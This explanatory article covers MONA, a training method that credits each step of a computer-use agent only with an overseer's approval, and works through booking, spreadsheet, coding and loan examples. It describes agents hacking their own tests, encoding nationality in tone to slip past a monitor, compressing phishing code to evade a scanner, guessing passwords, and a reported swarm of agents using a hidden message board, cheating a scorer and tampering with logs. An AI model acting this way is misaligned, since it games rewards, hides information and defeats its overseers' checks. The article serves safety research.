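# Whether the first general computer-using AI agents could be trained by approving each step instead of rewarding outcomes

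## Computer-using agents and the two ways to reward them

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer by reading the screen or other output and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Developers improve these agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score can depend on whether the agent completed the task, or it can come from an overseer, either a person or another model, who judges each step as the agent proposes it.

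An agent rewarded for results can learn any method that produces them, including a long one that its overseer would not understand. If the agent is rewarded only according to the overseer's opinion of each step, training doesn't reward such a method. But the agent may also end up less capable, because its reward doesn't depend on what actually worked.

### What the agent does

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which announced the model behind the web agent Operator, describes a loop. A screenshot is added to the model's context, the text and images it uses to produce its next output, alongside earlier screenshots and actions. The model reasons in writing about what to do, then clicks, scrolls or types. The loop repeats with a new screenshot until the task is done or the agent needs the user.

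Booking a restaurant table is a good example to keep in mind, and a realistic one: Information Age's *OpenAI launches computer using AI agent Operator* lists restaurant reservations among the tasks that OpenAI showed at the launch. Suppose the user asks for a table for four on Friday at seven. The restaurant's home page has two links, "Menu" and "Book". The agent writes a line to the effect that it needs the reservation form, clicks "Book", fills in the day, the time and the size of the party, and presses "Confirm". (Operator would stop before that last click, because OpenAI trained it to ask the user before it finalises anything with outside effects.)

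In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the *policy* chooses the next action from the current screen and the history. Here, the policy is the model itself. A *trajectory* is one whole attempt at a task, from the home page to the end. A *reward* is a number that the training process assigns to a trajectory or part of one. *From RL to IRL* (Mishra, 2026), a talk by a researcher at Amazon's AGI Lab, describes RL as a cycle of giving the agent a task, sampling attempts, computing a reward, and updating the model's weights with a widely used algorithm such as PPO or GRPO.

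Ordinary RL also credits an action with rewards that arrive later. For example, clicking "Book" has no value in itself and is credited only because a reservation follows.

### Three schemes that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent attempts the booking twice and gets the right table both times. In the first attempt, it misreads the page and clicks "Menu", then goes back, clicks "Book", fills in the form and confirms. In the second, it goes straight to "Book".

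Under an **outcome reward**, a checker examines the restaurant's reservations after the attempt and gives 1 if the right booking is there and 0 if it isn't. Both attempts earn 1, so the mistaken click is rewarded as much as the correct one. Over thousands of attempts, the correct click may still earn more on average, because detours sometimes end in failure, for example when the agent runs out of time. Outcome training can therefore teach good clicks without anyone labeling them, but it can also teach bad ones. If the restaurant is full and the agent finds a way to cancel a stranger's reservation before booking, the attempt still earns 1 because the reservations include a table for four on Friday at seven.

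An overseer could score every step from 0 to 1 for how useful it looks. "Menu" gets 0.1, going back gets 0.8, "Book" gets 0.9, the completed form 0.9 and the confirmation 1.0. If the algorithm credits each click with its own score plus all the later ones, the training is still ordinary RL on **step scores summed over the trajectory**, although many people would call it process supervision and assume that it differs in kind from training on outcomes. Here, the agent earns more by starting with a mistake. Opening with "Menu" is worth 3.7 and opening with "Book" only 2.8, because going back scores well and the agent can only do it after getting onto the wrong page.

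A developer can fix this particular flaw, for instance by adding a small penalty per step, but only if someone notices it. The more general problem is that an early step can earn credit by setting up later steps that the overseer will like.

**Per-step approval** uses the same scores but does not add them up. "Menu" gets 0.1 and "Book" gets 0.9, and nothing that happens afterwards changes either score.

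| Scheme | Credit for opening with "Menu" | Credit for opening with "Book" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Step scores, summed | 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.7 | 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8 |
| Per-step approval | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the last row, all the foresight comes from the overseer, who has to know when the agent clicks "Book" that the click leads to a form and the form to a reserved table. The score must be a forecast, because if the overseer waited to see whether the reservation went through before scoring the earlier clicks, the reward would depend on the outcome again. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this combination Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each update optimizes only the present step, using an approval score that accounts for consequences as far ahead as the overseer can foresee.

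### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano later grouped this design with a few related ones in Arbital's *Act based agents*, and wrote that their common drawback is that "they only have as much foresight as the user". He thought this limit was also part of the reason they are robust. A cleverer way to get a table earns no higher rating unless the overseer can see that it is clever, and the same is true of a cleverer way to do harm.

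In April 2022, the research organisation Ought took up a broader version of the question in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine-learning systems on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from systems built from steps that humans understand, with each step supervised, to systems that developers optimise as a whole for their final results. In one example, a developer could train an AI adviser on business decisions using the returns from its past advice, or train it to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped human supervisor.

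Ought preferred the supervised steps for two reasons. For some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, outcomes arrive too late to train on. A system trained without an outcome measure also has no such measure to game. But Ought acknowledged that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in vision and language. Its notion of process supervision is looser than per-step approval, and mainly means breaking tasks into understandable pieces. The arithmetic of the booking example shows that scoring those pieces doesn't determine how credit passes between them.

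The MONA paper of January 2025 is about that movement of credit. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah present the method as a way to keep an agent to strategies whose value humans can predict, without relying on humans to catch it when it tries others. The idea was not new, as Rohin Shah said in the comments. He traced it to Christiano, partly by way of the researcher Jonathan Uesato. The paper added a more rigorous statement of the idea, a clear separation from other things called process supervision, and experiments on two-step tasks with language models and a longer toy problem in a grid world. None of the experiments involved a desktop or a browser.

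### The question of January 2025

That gap led Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, to ask under the post what MONA would look like for a general-purpose computer-using agent, "such as what the first AGI systems might look like". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can.) In his own sketch, the agent performs about a trillion basic actions on a computer. For each action, two models argue for and against it and a third judges, using about 10,000 tokens of text in total. The judge's verdict becomes the reward, and the judge never sees what the action led to. Kokotajlo worried that the agent would learn to please the judges without getting anything done.

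Shah found the set-up reasonable and the worry overstated for agents of modest ability. He thought an ordinary human overseer, or perhaps a language model, would be enough, without a debate. In his example of booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu". The sensible next steps are then to go back and click "Book", and an overseer who can see the history is unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The resulting agent sometimes clicks the wrong link but still books the table. Shah concluded that a useful agent should be feasible, but explicitly took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes. He also suggested using larger steps than single clicks and letting the overseer see each action's immediate result.

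This is an informed judgement about an easy task. A single booking has few steps, the overseer knows how restaurant websites work, and a wrong click wastes only seconds. The answer does not cover what happens when a task has hundreds of steps, or when the overseer would not know which link to click.

In *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo asked whether MONA meant only using process feedback. Shah replied that it also meant not passing rewards back in time, which is a partly separate choice because a developer can collect process feedback and still pass it back. In the paper's main experiments, MONA and ordinary RL received identical feedback and differed only in whether they passed rewards back.

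Kokotajlo also asked why, if the method worked, companies weren't already using it. Shah declined to speculate about companies, but said that MONA often earns less observable reward than ordinary RL, which optimises that reward directly. Because there was little serious reward hacking at the time (getting a high training score through behaviour the designer would not want), he thought a developer probably wouldn't want to use MONA. That judgement depended on the conditions of early 2025, and it weakens as agents get better at gaming their rewards.

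### The agents of 2026 and how they learn

At its launch in January 2025, OpenAI's agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on full operating systems, while people completed 72.4%. On a task similar to the restaurant booking, finding a concert hall in London for a given day, OpenAI reported that the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt contained detailed hints and 3 of 10 when the prompt was vaguer.

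The tests have since become much longer. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with under 30 in the first version. *OSWorld 2.0* lists ChatGPT Agent and Gemini Computer Use among recently deployed systems. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the new version has 108 workflows with a median human completion time of about 1.6 hours, and the failures under study include losing track of constraints and of intermediate information. An overseer who approved every action in one of these workflows would make hundreds of judgements per attempt.

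OSWorld 2.0 scores may not be directly comparable across papers, because the tasks and tools can differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both binary accuracy, which counts a task only if it earns full marks, and partial accuracy, which averages the marks over all 108 tasks. Its agent can run shell commands as well as click, whereas most of the official baselines only click and type. *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a later release of the benchmark and an 82-task subset that runs offline.

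METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls to half. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These results don't translate directly into skill at operating a computer with a mouse. In a 2025 exchange with Kokotajlo, Thane Ruthenis noted that METR itself had acknowledged that its test environments were unrealistically clean. Websites have pop-ups, expired sessions and misleading advertisements.

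It is harder to establish how developers trained the commercial agents. When OpenAI announced its agent, it attributed the agent's reasoning to reinforcement learning but didn't specify the reward. Outcome rewards are a fair guess, since checking a finished task takes little effort and suits the algorithms.

Mishra describes his method in more detail. He starts from RL on outcomes, with a verifier that may be a database lookup, a set of unit tests, or another model with a marking scheme. He also describes failures in early training runs. One agent, asked to submit an expense, found that its session had expired and guessed passwords until the account locked. Another clicked a "Submit" button inside an advertisement and began typing personal details into a stranger's website. A check on the finished task can miss such actions, so his remedy includes process rewards that penalise dangerous intermediate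 actions. These penalties are step scores, but PPO and GRPO, as developers normally run them, would count them along with other later rewards when crediting an earlier click, so a recipe of this kind would still be ordinary RL.

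## Crediting each step only with its own approval

MONA can work with the same step scores as a recipe like Mishra's. It changes only how far back they travel.

### The two objectives

Let s stand for the state the agent is in (the current screen and the history), a for the action it takes there and r for the reward, with subscripts to number the steps. At step i, ordinary RL favours the action with the highest expected value of

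r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the trajectory. The opening term is the reward for the present action, and the rest are rewards for actions the agent has yet to take. The developer sets γ, the *discount factor*, somewhere between 0 and 1 to fix how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 they count in full, which gives the summed scores of the booking example. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 90% of its face value.

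Under MONA, training at step i favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the task's immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that the immediate reward will often be zero at intermediate steps, because the agent hasn't achieved the outcome yet. In the restaurant case, rᴵ might be 1 for the "Confirm" click that completes a valid reservation and 0 for every other click. The earlier clicks get no share of that 1, so the only reward for clicking "Book" is the overseer's approval of that click.

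Setting γ = 0 in the ordinary objective leaves only the present reward. MONA is therefore ordinary RL with a discount factor of zero and a reward that includes the overseer's foresight, in the form of approval. Neither change is much use alone. Without approval, an agent with a discount factor of zero would learn nothing about clicking "Book", because that click brings no immediate reward. With approval but γ near 1, the agent can increase its total reward by setting up later steps that the overseer will like, as it did by opening with "Menu".

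The change to the training code is small. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent work through the whole task, then cut the recorded trajectory into one-step episodes. They add the approval to each reward if the reward doesn't already include it, and run their usual policy-gradient update, which makes actions more likely if they scored better than expected. The agent still sees the pages its earlier clicks lead to and learns how to act on them.

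### Where the foresight comes from

In ordinary RL, an agent gains foresight through optimisation. Attempts that include a helpful early action get more reward on average, so the agent learns to take that action more often, even if nobody knows why it helps. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned "Move 37" this way, and the move surprised human experts. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would have been difficult or impossible to teach with MONA, because human overseers lacked the foresight behind it.

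Under MONA, the agent can still find better ways to do a single step, such as a quicker way to fill in a form, but the overseer has to supply any foresight about later steps.

MONA can do better than copy the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a case where an expert can finish the task from any state, though not always in the best way, and the approval for each possible action equals the reward the expert would go on to collect after it. An agent that always takes the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval will then earn at least as much as the expert from every state, because the expert's usual action is always among its options. For example, a clerk who always reaches the booking form through the site map would, if asked to rate the direct link, recognise that it leads to the same form sooner. An agent trained on the clerk's ratings could therefore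 learn to use the link, while one trained to imitate the clerk would still go through the site map.

If the approval instead reflects how a perfect agent would continue, MONA yields a perfect agent. These proofs show what is possible, but they assume exact forecasts and flawless optimisation, which no human overseer can provide. They also measure success by the task's own reward. If that reward has a loophole, an overseer who forecast the reward perfectly and cared about nothing else would approve of steps towards the loophole. For MONA to be safe, the overseer has to judge whether a step serves the task's purpose, which the designer has not managed to write into the reward.

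### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to merge two spreadsheets of invoices. The agent first writes a check for its own work, then merges the sheets and runs the check. A thorough check compares every amount in the merged sheet with the originals, while a lax one only counts the rows. The overseer gives the thorough check 0.8 and the lax one 0.7, since counting rows is a reasonable but incomplete test. The merge is then scored on how well it passes the check. It mangles some amounts, which only the thorough check catches, so the same merge gets 0.5 with the thorough check and 1.0 with the lax one.

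| Check the agent writes | Score for the check | Score for the merge | Credit to the check, ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Credit to the check, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Lax | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary RL teaches the agent to write lax checks, because a lax check is worth 1.7 in total and a thorough one 1.3. Myopic optimisation counts only the approval for the current step, which is 0.8 for a thorough check and 0.7 for a lax one, so it teaches the agent to write thorough checks. Moderate discounting wouldn't change the result for ordinary RL. With a discount factor of γ, the thorough check is worth 0.8 + 0.5γ and the lax one 0.7 + γ, so the lax check is worth more whenever γ is above 0.2.

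The agent trained with MONA gets the lower total, but it still learns from the 0.5. Once it faces a thorough check, it can raise its score by merging the amounts correctly, so its merges should improve with practice. The other agent already gets full marks, so better merges wouldn't raise its score.

This result depends on the overseer rating the thorough check a tenth of a point higher than the lax one. If both checks got 0.7, MONA would push in neither direction, and the agent would keep writing whichever kind it wrote before training. If the overseer preferred the lax check, perhaps because it was shorter and easier to read, MONA too would teach the agent to write it. The overseer only has to rate the step that sets up the abuse slightly below the honest alternative, which it can do without foreseeing the abuse.

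Lindner expects this to be the usual case. He told Filan that the preparations for tampering with a reward tend to look strange for the task, and that an overseer may give a strange step a low rating without knowing its purpose.

### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a general theorem about incentives (Theorem 3.1). The theorem uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Clicking "Book" affects the page that loads, that page affects the next one, and each page affects the reward the agent can get there. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. The agent then has a reason to influence that thing to get the reward.

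For an agent trained with ordinary RL, the paths from an action to the rewards that count for it run through every later state and reward. When the agent clicks "Book", it therefore has a reason to influence the form, the confirmation page and the checker that will examine the reservation. An agent trained with MONA has a control incentive only over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval. Arrows still run from the click to later pages, because the click still changes what happens there, but none of them leads to a reward that counts for the click.

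The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval. If it sends a written explanation with each click, it has a reason to make the explanation persuasive, whether or not it is true. The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on anything that happens later in the task, since that would restore the missing path.

A theorem about rewards is also limited because a model can bring bad behaviour with it that training never rewards. Filan distinguished this from bad behaviour that training does reward, and Lindner agreed that MONA is mostly about the latter. A computer-use agent starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, possibly including tricks from earlier rounds of ordinary RL. Training with MONA removes such a trick only if its steps score worse than the alternatives. That happened in a grid world called Camera Dropbox, when Farquhar and colleagues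 started from an agent that always hacked its reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) has since revisited the same grid world.

The lack of an incentive also doesn't rule out multi-step reward hacking altogether. A step that looks good for ordinary reasons might happen to set up a hack, which the agent could then exploit. Farquhar and colleagues consider this unlikely in realistic tasks and much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks. That seems right, but it is a judgement about how often good-looking steps set up hacks, which the theorem doesn't settle.

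### Test-driven Development

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on language models in two tasks of two steps each. The agent in both tasks was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast and fairly small Google model. The method and ordinary RL used the same rewards, and the first step's reward served as its approval. Only ordinary RL also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

The coding task, Test-driven Development, resembles the spreadsheet example. The agent reads a short Python problem, writes ten unit tests (small programs that check whether code gives the right answer), and then writes the code. Its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. A separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which isn't trained during the experiment, rates the tests for validity and correctness. The rater's instructions don't mention coverage, so ten correct tests of the same trivial case can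 earn full marks. The task represents a developer who cannot check the answers and has to rely on the agent's tests.

There were 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems. Each came with ten to twenty reliable tests, which were used to measure the code's actual quality and not to compute the reward.

After about 500 training updates, the agent trained with ordinary RL was hacking its reward. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the input unchanged. Later it switched to a more stable hack, in which the code returned a constant. The agent trained with MONA called Python's sorting function.

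Across runs with different random seeds, the agent trained with ordinary RL earned more of the reward measured in training, while the MONA agent wrote code that did better on the reliable tests. Both agents tried the hack during training, so lack of exposure doesn't explain why the MONA agent didn't learn it.

The difference appeared before the cheating was obvious. One problem was to write code that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 updates, the ordinary RL agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. Both agents' tests contained mistakes.

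One artificial feature of the experiment is its prompt, which told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. The researchers wanted room for improvement, and Gemini had already had so much training on similar problems that it could hardly improve otherwise. They acknowledge that the prompt subtly affects what the agent explores. The prompt matters more for the claim that MONA teaches the agent something than for the claim that it avoids the hack. With a normal prompt, the agent trained with ordinary RL still learned to hack. The MONA agent still didn't, but it also learned nothing new.

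The reward weights also favoured the hack. The reward for good tests counted for a tenth as much as the reward for the code, so an agent trained with ordinary RL could lose almost all of its reward for tests and still gain overall if its code passed. Long code was also penalised. For typical answers the penalty ranged from 0.2 to 1.0, and the top of that range equalled the whole reward for passing every test. An agent that controls its own tests can shorten its code by making the tests trivial. The experiment shows that ordinary RL will find a hack that is rewarded this generously, but not how often real training offers one.

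Filan also asked Lindner why the MONA agent wrote better tests if correct but trivial ones earned full marks. Lindner said that the model didn't tend to write trivial tests in the first place, and that the rater probably gave higher scores to fuller sets of tests even though nobody had told it to. His team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thought the rater was a fair stand-in for a person, who would find ten copies of one test odd.

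Filan had reason to remain sceptical. MONA removed the pressure to write bad tests, but the tests' quality came from the rater's unstated taste and the model's existing habits. In the spreadsheet example, this would be the case where the two checks score almost the same.

The agents also found a hack that needs only one step. Given a proper set of tests, an agent can write code that lists each test's input and returns the expected answer, without solving the problem. MONA does not discourage this, and Lindner said the penalty on long code limited it.

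### Loan Applications

In the other language-model task, the agent passes information to itself. It first reads a loan application and summarises the relevant factors. In the next step it sees only the summary, and accepts or rejects the loan. It earns 1 for agreeing with the recorded decision and loses 1 for disagreeing. A monitor, again a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalises the agent if the summary mentions or hints at the applicant's nationality.

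Farquhar and colleagues designed the applications to give the agent an incentive to use nationality. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the recorded decision 70% of the time. Nationality predicted it 100% of the time, because every accepted applicant was Welsh and every rejected one was English. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A reliably higher average means that information about nationality is influencing the decisions.

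Across five random seeds, ordinary RL exceeded the limit, and MONA came close to it without going over. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both agents, so it did not help tell them apart.

To test whether nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers swapped the label "Welsh" for "English", or the reverse, and left the rest of the application and the correct answer unchanged. The ordinary RL agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

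The ordinary RL agent passed the information on through its tone. In one pair of summaries, the applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, the agent mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers made her English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Either remark would look normal in a real loan file, and a person reading the summaries one at a time would probably miss the pattern, as the monitor did.

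The monitor's penalty did not stop the agent from hiding what it was doing, but apparently did not cause the hiding either. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the agent for discussing nationality. The agent still encoded nationality in the tone and didn't mention it openly. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to discuss nationality in this context, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried during training. The final reward gave the agent the incentive to send the hidden message.

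The two steps might have been working together, or the agent might simply have written slanted summaries that would sway any reader. To find out, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of the original model that had no loan training and measured how much worse it did than the trained agent. Early in ordinary RL the gap was small, so the agent was relying on how the untrained model already responded to tone. The gap grew later, as the agent got better at reading its own signals. MONA prevents both behaviors, because it never credits the summary with the reward for the decision.

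The result matters for computer-use agents because developers already penalise dangerous intermediate actions, as Mishra does. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by using a computer and discovers that it can send phishing emails, but is caught by a scanner on outgoing code. If the developer penalises the agent for setting off the scanner and continues with ordinary RL, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that an agent trained with MONA would not learn this, since compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. But their argument assumes that compressing and sending the code are separate steps. If the agent does both in one step, escaping the penalty raises that step's reward, and MONA has no future credit to remove.

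Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction task in which ordinary RL failed to find a hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and could have earned more by taking turns to win at very low prices. During training, both agents tried forms of collusion, such as using the opening bid as a coded signal, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Ordinary RL may therefore fail to settle on a profitable multi-step scheme even when one exists.

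### Reward hacking by frontier agents

The researchers built loopholes into the loan and coding tasks, which they tested with a small model. More recent evidence concerns much stronger agents and loopholes that were not created to demonstrate MONA.

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run on the same harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, though the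 finding is unfavorable to OpenAI.

The following month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an incident that lasted several days and involved far more planning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. They write that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

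About 1,200 agents, each in its own supposedly separate environment, used an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on, and that they then spent days trying to get its scorer to accept the cheats. Some of their efforts went into tampering with logs.

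This looks much like the behaviour that MONA is meant to remove. Studying how a scorer works contributes nothing to the task and makes sense only as a way to raise a later score. An overseer judging that step by itself would have little reason to approve it, even without guessing where it would lead.

The incident also weakens the advice Farquhar and colleagues gave developers in early 2025, which was to try better monitoring before MONA. Monitoring relies on logs, and these agents tried to alter them.

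Whether outcome rewards caused any of this is much less clear than it is in the experiments. With the loans and the unit tests, the researchers changed only how credit was assigned to each step, and the hacking disappeared. METR measured how often a finished model cheated, without a comparison of this kind, so its results can't show what kind of training produced the habit. The Hugging Face investigators likewise studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning during the incident, after the agents had already been trained.

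METR treats the cause as unresolved. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Other possible causes are that a model can learn about cheating from what people have written, and that a prompt telling it to succeed by any means may lead it to cheat. These causes can also combine, since reinforcement learning may strengthen a habit that a model picked up elsewhere.

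Outcome rewards are still a plausible cause of the cheating, because rewarding an agent when it fools a checker in training could teach it how checkers work. But even if they are the cause, MONA would remove only the cheats that need preparation over many steps. An agent could still cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that returns the expected answers. A developer could measure MONA's effect by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks and scores, passing later rewards back to earlier steps in only one, and counting how often each copy cheats and how many steps its cheats take.

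## How much work counts as one step

MONA removes the credit that passes between steps, so its effect depends on where the developer puts the boundaries. In the phishing example, compressing the code and sending it could be two steps or one. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack as one that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. If the developer gives a single verdict on the whole sequence, the same hack becomes a single-step hack, which MONA does nothing to prevent.

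### Small steps and large steps

Small steps are easier to judge. David Lindner told Filan (2025) that a model has far more ways to trick its overseer in ten steps than in one. It can also use the early steps to reach a situation that people don't understand, where they may trust the numerical score for lack of better evidence. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues add that a single action can do less damage, and that a hack confined to one step is more likely to be useless than dangerous. That holds only while steps are short, because an agent could fit a complete phishing campaign into a long enough step.

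In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues explain that a step ends with a reward, or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to. They suspect that several steps tend to be harder to evaluate than one step of similar length, because the agent can change course after each response. For example, an overseer can read a script of a hundred commands before it runs, but a hundred clicks could go in many more directions if the agent chooses each one after seeing the previous page.

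Larger steps require less foresight from the overseer, and there are fewer of them to judge. Suppose a user wants to change an obscure setting, and the overseer knows what the right setting looks like but not which of six menus contains it. Approving single clicks would teach the agent little, because the overseer doesn't know which clicks lead to the setting. If a step instead lasts until the agent finds the setting, the agent can try the menus, and training will reinforce the route that worked. This is ordinary RL inside the step, so the agent could also learn reward hacks that fit within it.

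### How large a step can safely be

Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be safely smaller than the smallest one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They also want the overseer to be able to evaluate the step accurately, so the developer has to respect the tighter of the two limits. The safe step might be long for a weak agent and very short for a strongly superhuman one, though they don't claim to know how short.

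The rule is awkward for computer use because harm doesn't grow steadily with the number of actions. An agent can spend an hour reading web pages and change almost nothing, then send an email or wipe a folder with one keystroke. If a single keystroke could do unacceptable harm, no step is small enough, and the developer has to take that action away from the agent or check it before it runs. The researchers mention taking actions away, such as preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting a file, but warn that the agent can usually get the same result in many other ways.

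They suggest starting from the environment's natural units, such as one turn of a conversation or one HTTP call (a single request to a web server). Rohin Shah proposed larger steps in a reply to Kokotajlo under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. If Kokotajlo's basic actions were about ten tokens long, enough for "click this button", Shah would let the agent take perhaps 100 of them in each step. That would reduce Kokotajlo's trillion judgements to ten billion. The average workflow in OSWorld 2.0, at more than 250 actions, would take about three steps.

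Shah gave the number as a rough guide for a fairly weak agent. Still, a hundred actions is more than enough to book a restaurant table, so the entire booking would be judged as one step.

### The booking at three sizes

Suppose the restaurant is full on Friday at seven, and the agent finds that changing a number in the web address opens other people's reservations. It could cancel one and take the table.

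| Size of step | What the overseer judges | Where the cancellation appears |
|---|---|---|
| One click or keystroke | Whether this action looks useful on this page, given the history | As its own action, after another odd one that opens a stranger's reservation |
| One sub-goal, such as "find a table at seven" | Whether the stretch of work is a sensible way to reach the sub-goal | Among the searches and page loads of that stretch |
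| The whole booking | Whether the attempt is a good way to get the table | Anywhere in the attempt |

The overseer's decision is easy when each step is a single action. The user has no reservation yet, so the agent has no good reason to open one, and the overseer gives that action a low score.

When each step is a sub-goal, the result depends on how closely the overseer reads. An overseer who checks every action will find the cancellation, but one who looks only at the end of the sub-goal will see a form with a free table at seven and approve. Training then reinforces every action in that sub-goal, including the cancellation, because they all share one score. MONA still stops the agent from preparing the cancellation during an earlier sub-goal, unless the overseer approves of the preparation itself.

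If the whole booking counts as one step, an overseer who checks only the final reservation is giving an outcome reward. An overseer who reads the full record can do better, but must find any bad action among the ordinary ones.

A developer can vary the size of a step. Steps could be long while the agent reads menus and opening hours, and short when it is about to submit, pay, delete or send something. OpenAI's Operator already stops to ask the user at roughly those points, though as a safeguard during use rather than to assign credit in training.

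### Thinking privately, then proposing a step

In another design, the AI has no contact with the outside world during a step. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called this process-based supervision and credited the idea mainly to Christiano. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reconstructs it in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), after an exchange in which Karnofsky corrected his first understanding of it.

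The agent first thinks about what to do next, within a time limit. During this time it has no internet connection or contact with people, but it may consult a stored copy of the web. It ends by proposing something it can't do from inside this closed environment. The proposal may be a task for a person, or something a simple program can carry out at once, such as sending a particular email or typing a command on a server.

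For a small fraction of proposals, the developer pauses the agent before it acts and audits the proposal. The auditors may have the agent repeat its thinking a few times and compare the results. They judge how reasonable the proposal looks without carrying it out, and the developer updates the model based on their judgment. The update applies only to what the agent did since the end of the previous step and treats everything earlier as fixed.

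As a result, training never assigns credit across a period in which the agent acted on the world and saw what happened. Byrnes illustrates the benefit with an agent that stumbles on a slightly manipulative or power-seeking action, does better because of it, and becomes bolder as training keeps rewarding the success. Under Karnofsky's design, each credited stretch contains only thinking, so the agent can't learn from such a success. Byrnes agrees that the design solves this particular problem.

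The audits train the agent but don't screen every action. If auditors check one proposal in a hundred, a harmful proposal has a 99% chance of going ahead, so the developer is relying on the agent to behave the same way whether or not anyone checks.

The design suits Byrnes's engineering examples better than it suits computer use. An agent can think about lidar for hours without acting, but to find out whether a restaurant has a free table, it must load a live page, which is already an outside action. Under a strict version of the design, the agent would have to stop and propose an action at almost every page. It could work for longer on a saved copy of the site, or propose a script that makes several requests in a row, but then it would have to choose its actions before seeing the live site's responses.

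A step can also involve little action and a lot of thought. In one of Byrnes's examples, the agent brainstorms for five hours, while nobody can see what it is thinking, and then proposes to send an email. The verdict on the email reinforces whatever happened during those five hours. Training will therefore improve any habit of thought that leads to better verdicts, such as setting subgoals, planning ahead, inventing new methods, noticing gaps in its own knowledge, and predicting how the auditors will react.

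Byrnes worries that an agent with long-term aims of its own would need the same abilities to carry out a harmful plan that begins with its next proposal. Limiting the agent's private thinking would ease this worry, but he doubts that an agent limited this way could do much useful work. He doesn't know where to set the limit, saying only that an hour with a large scratchpad is more worrying than a single pass through GPT-4.

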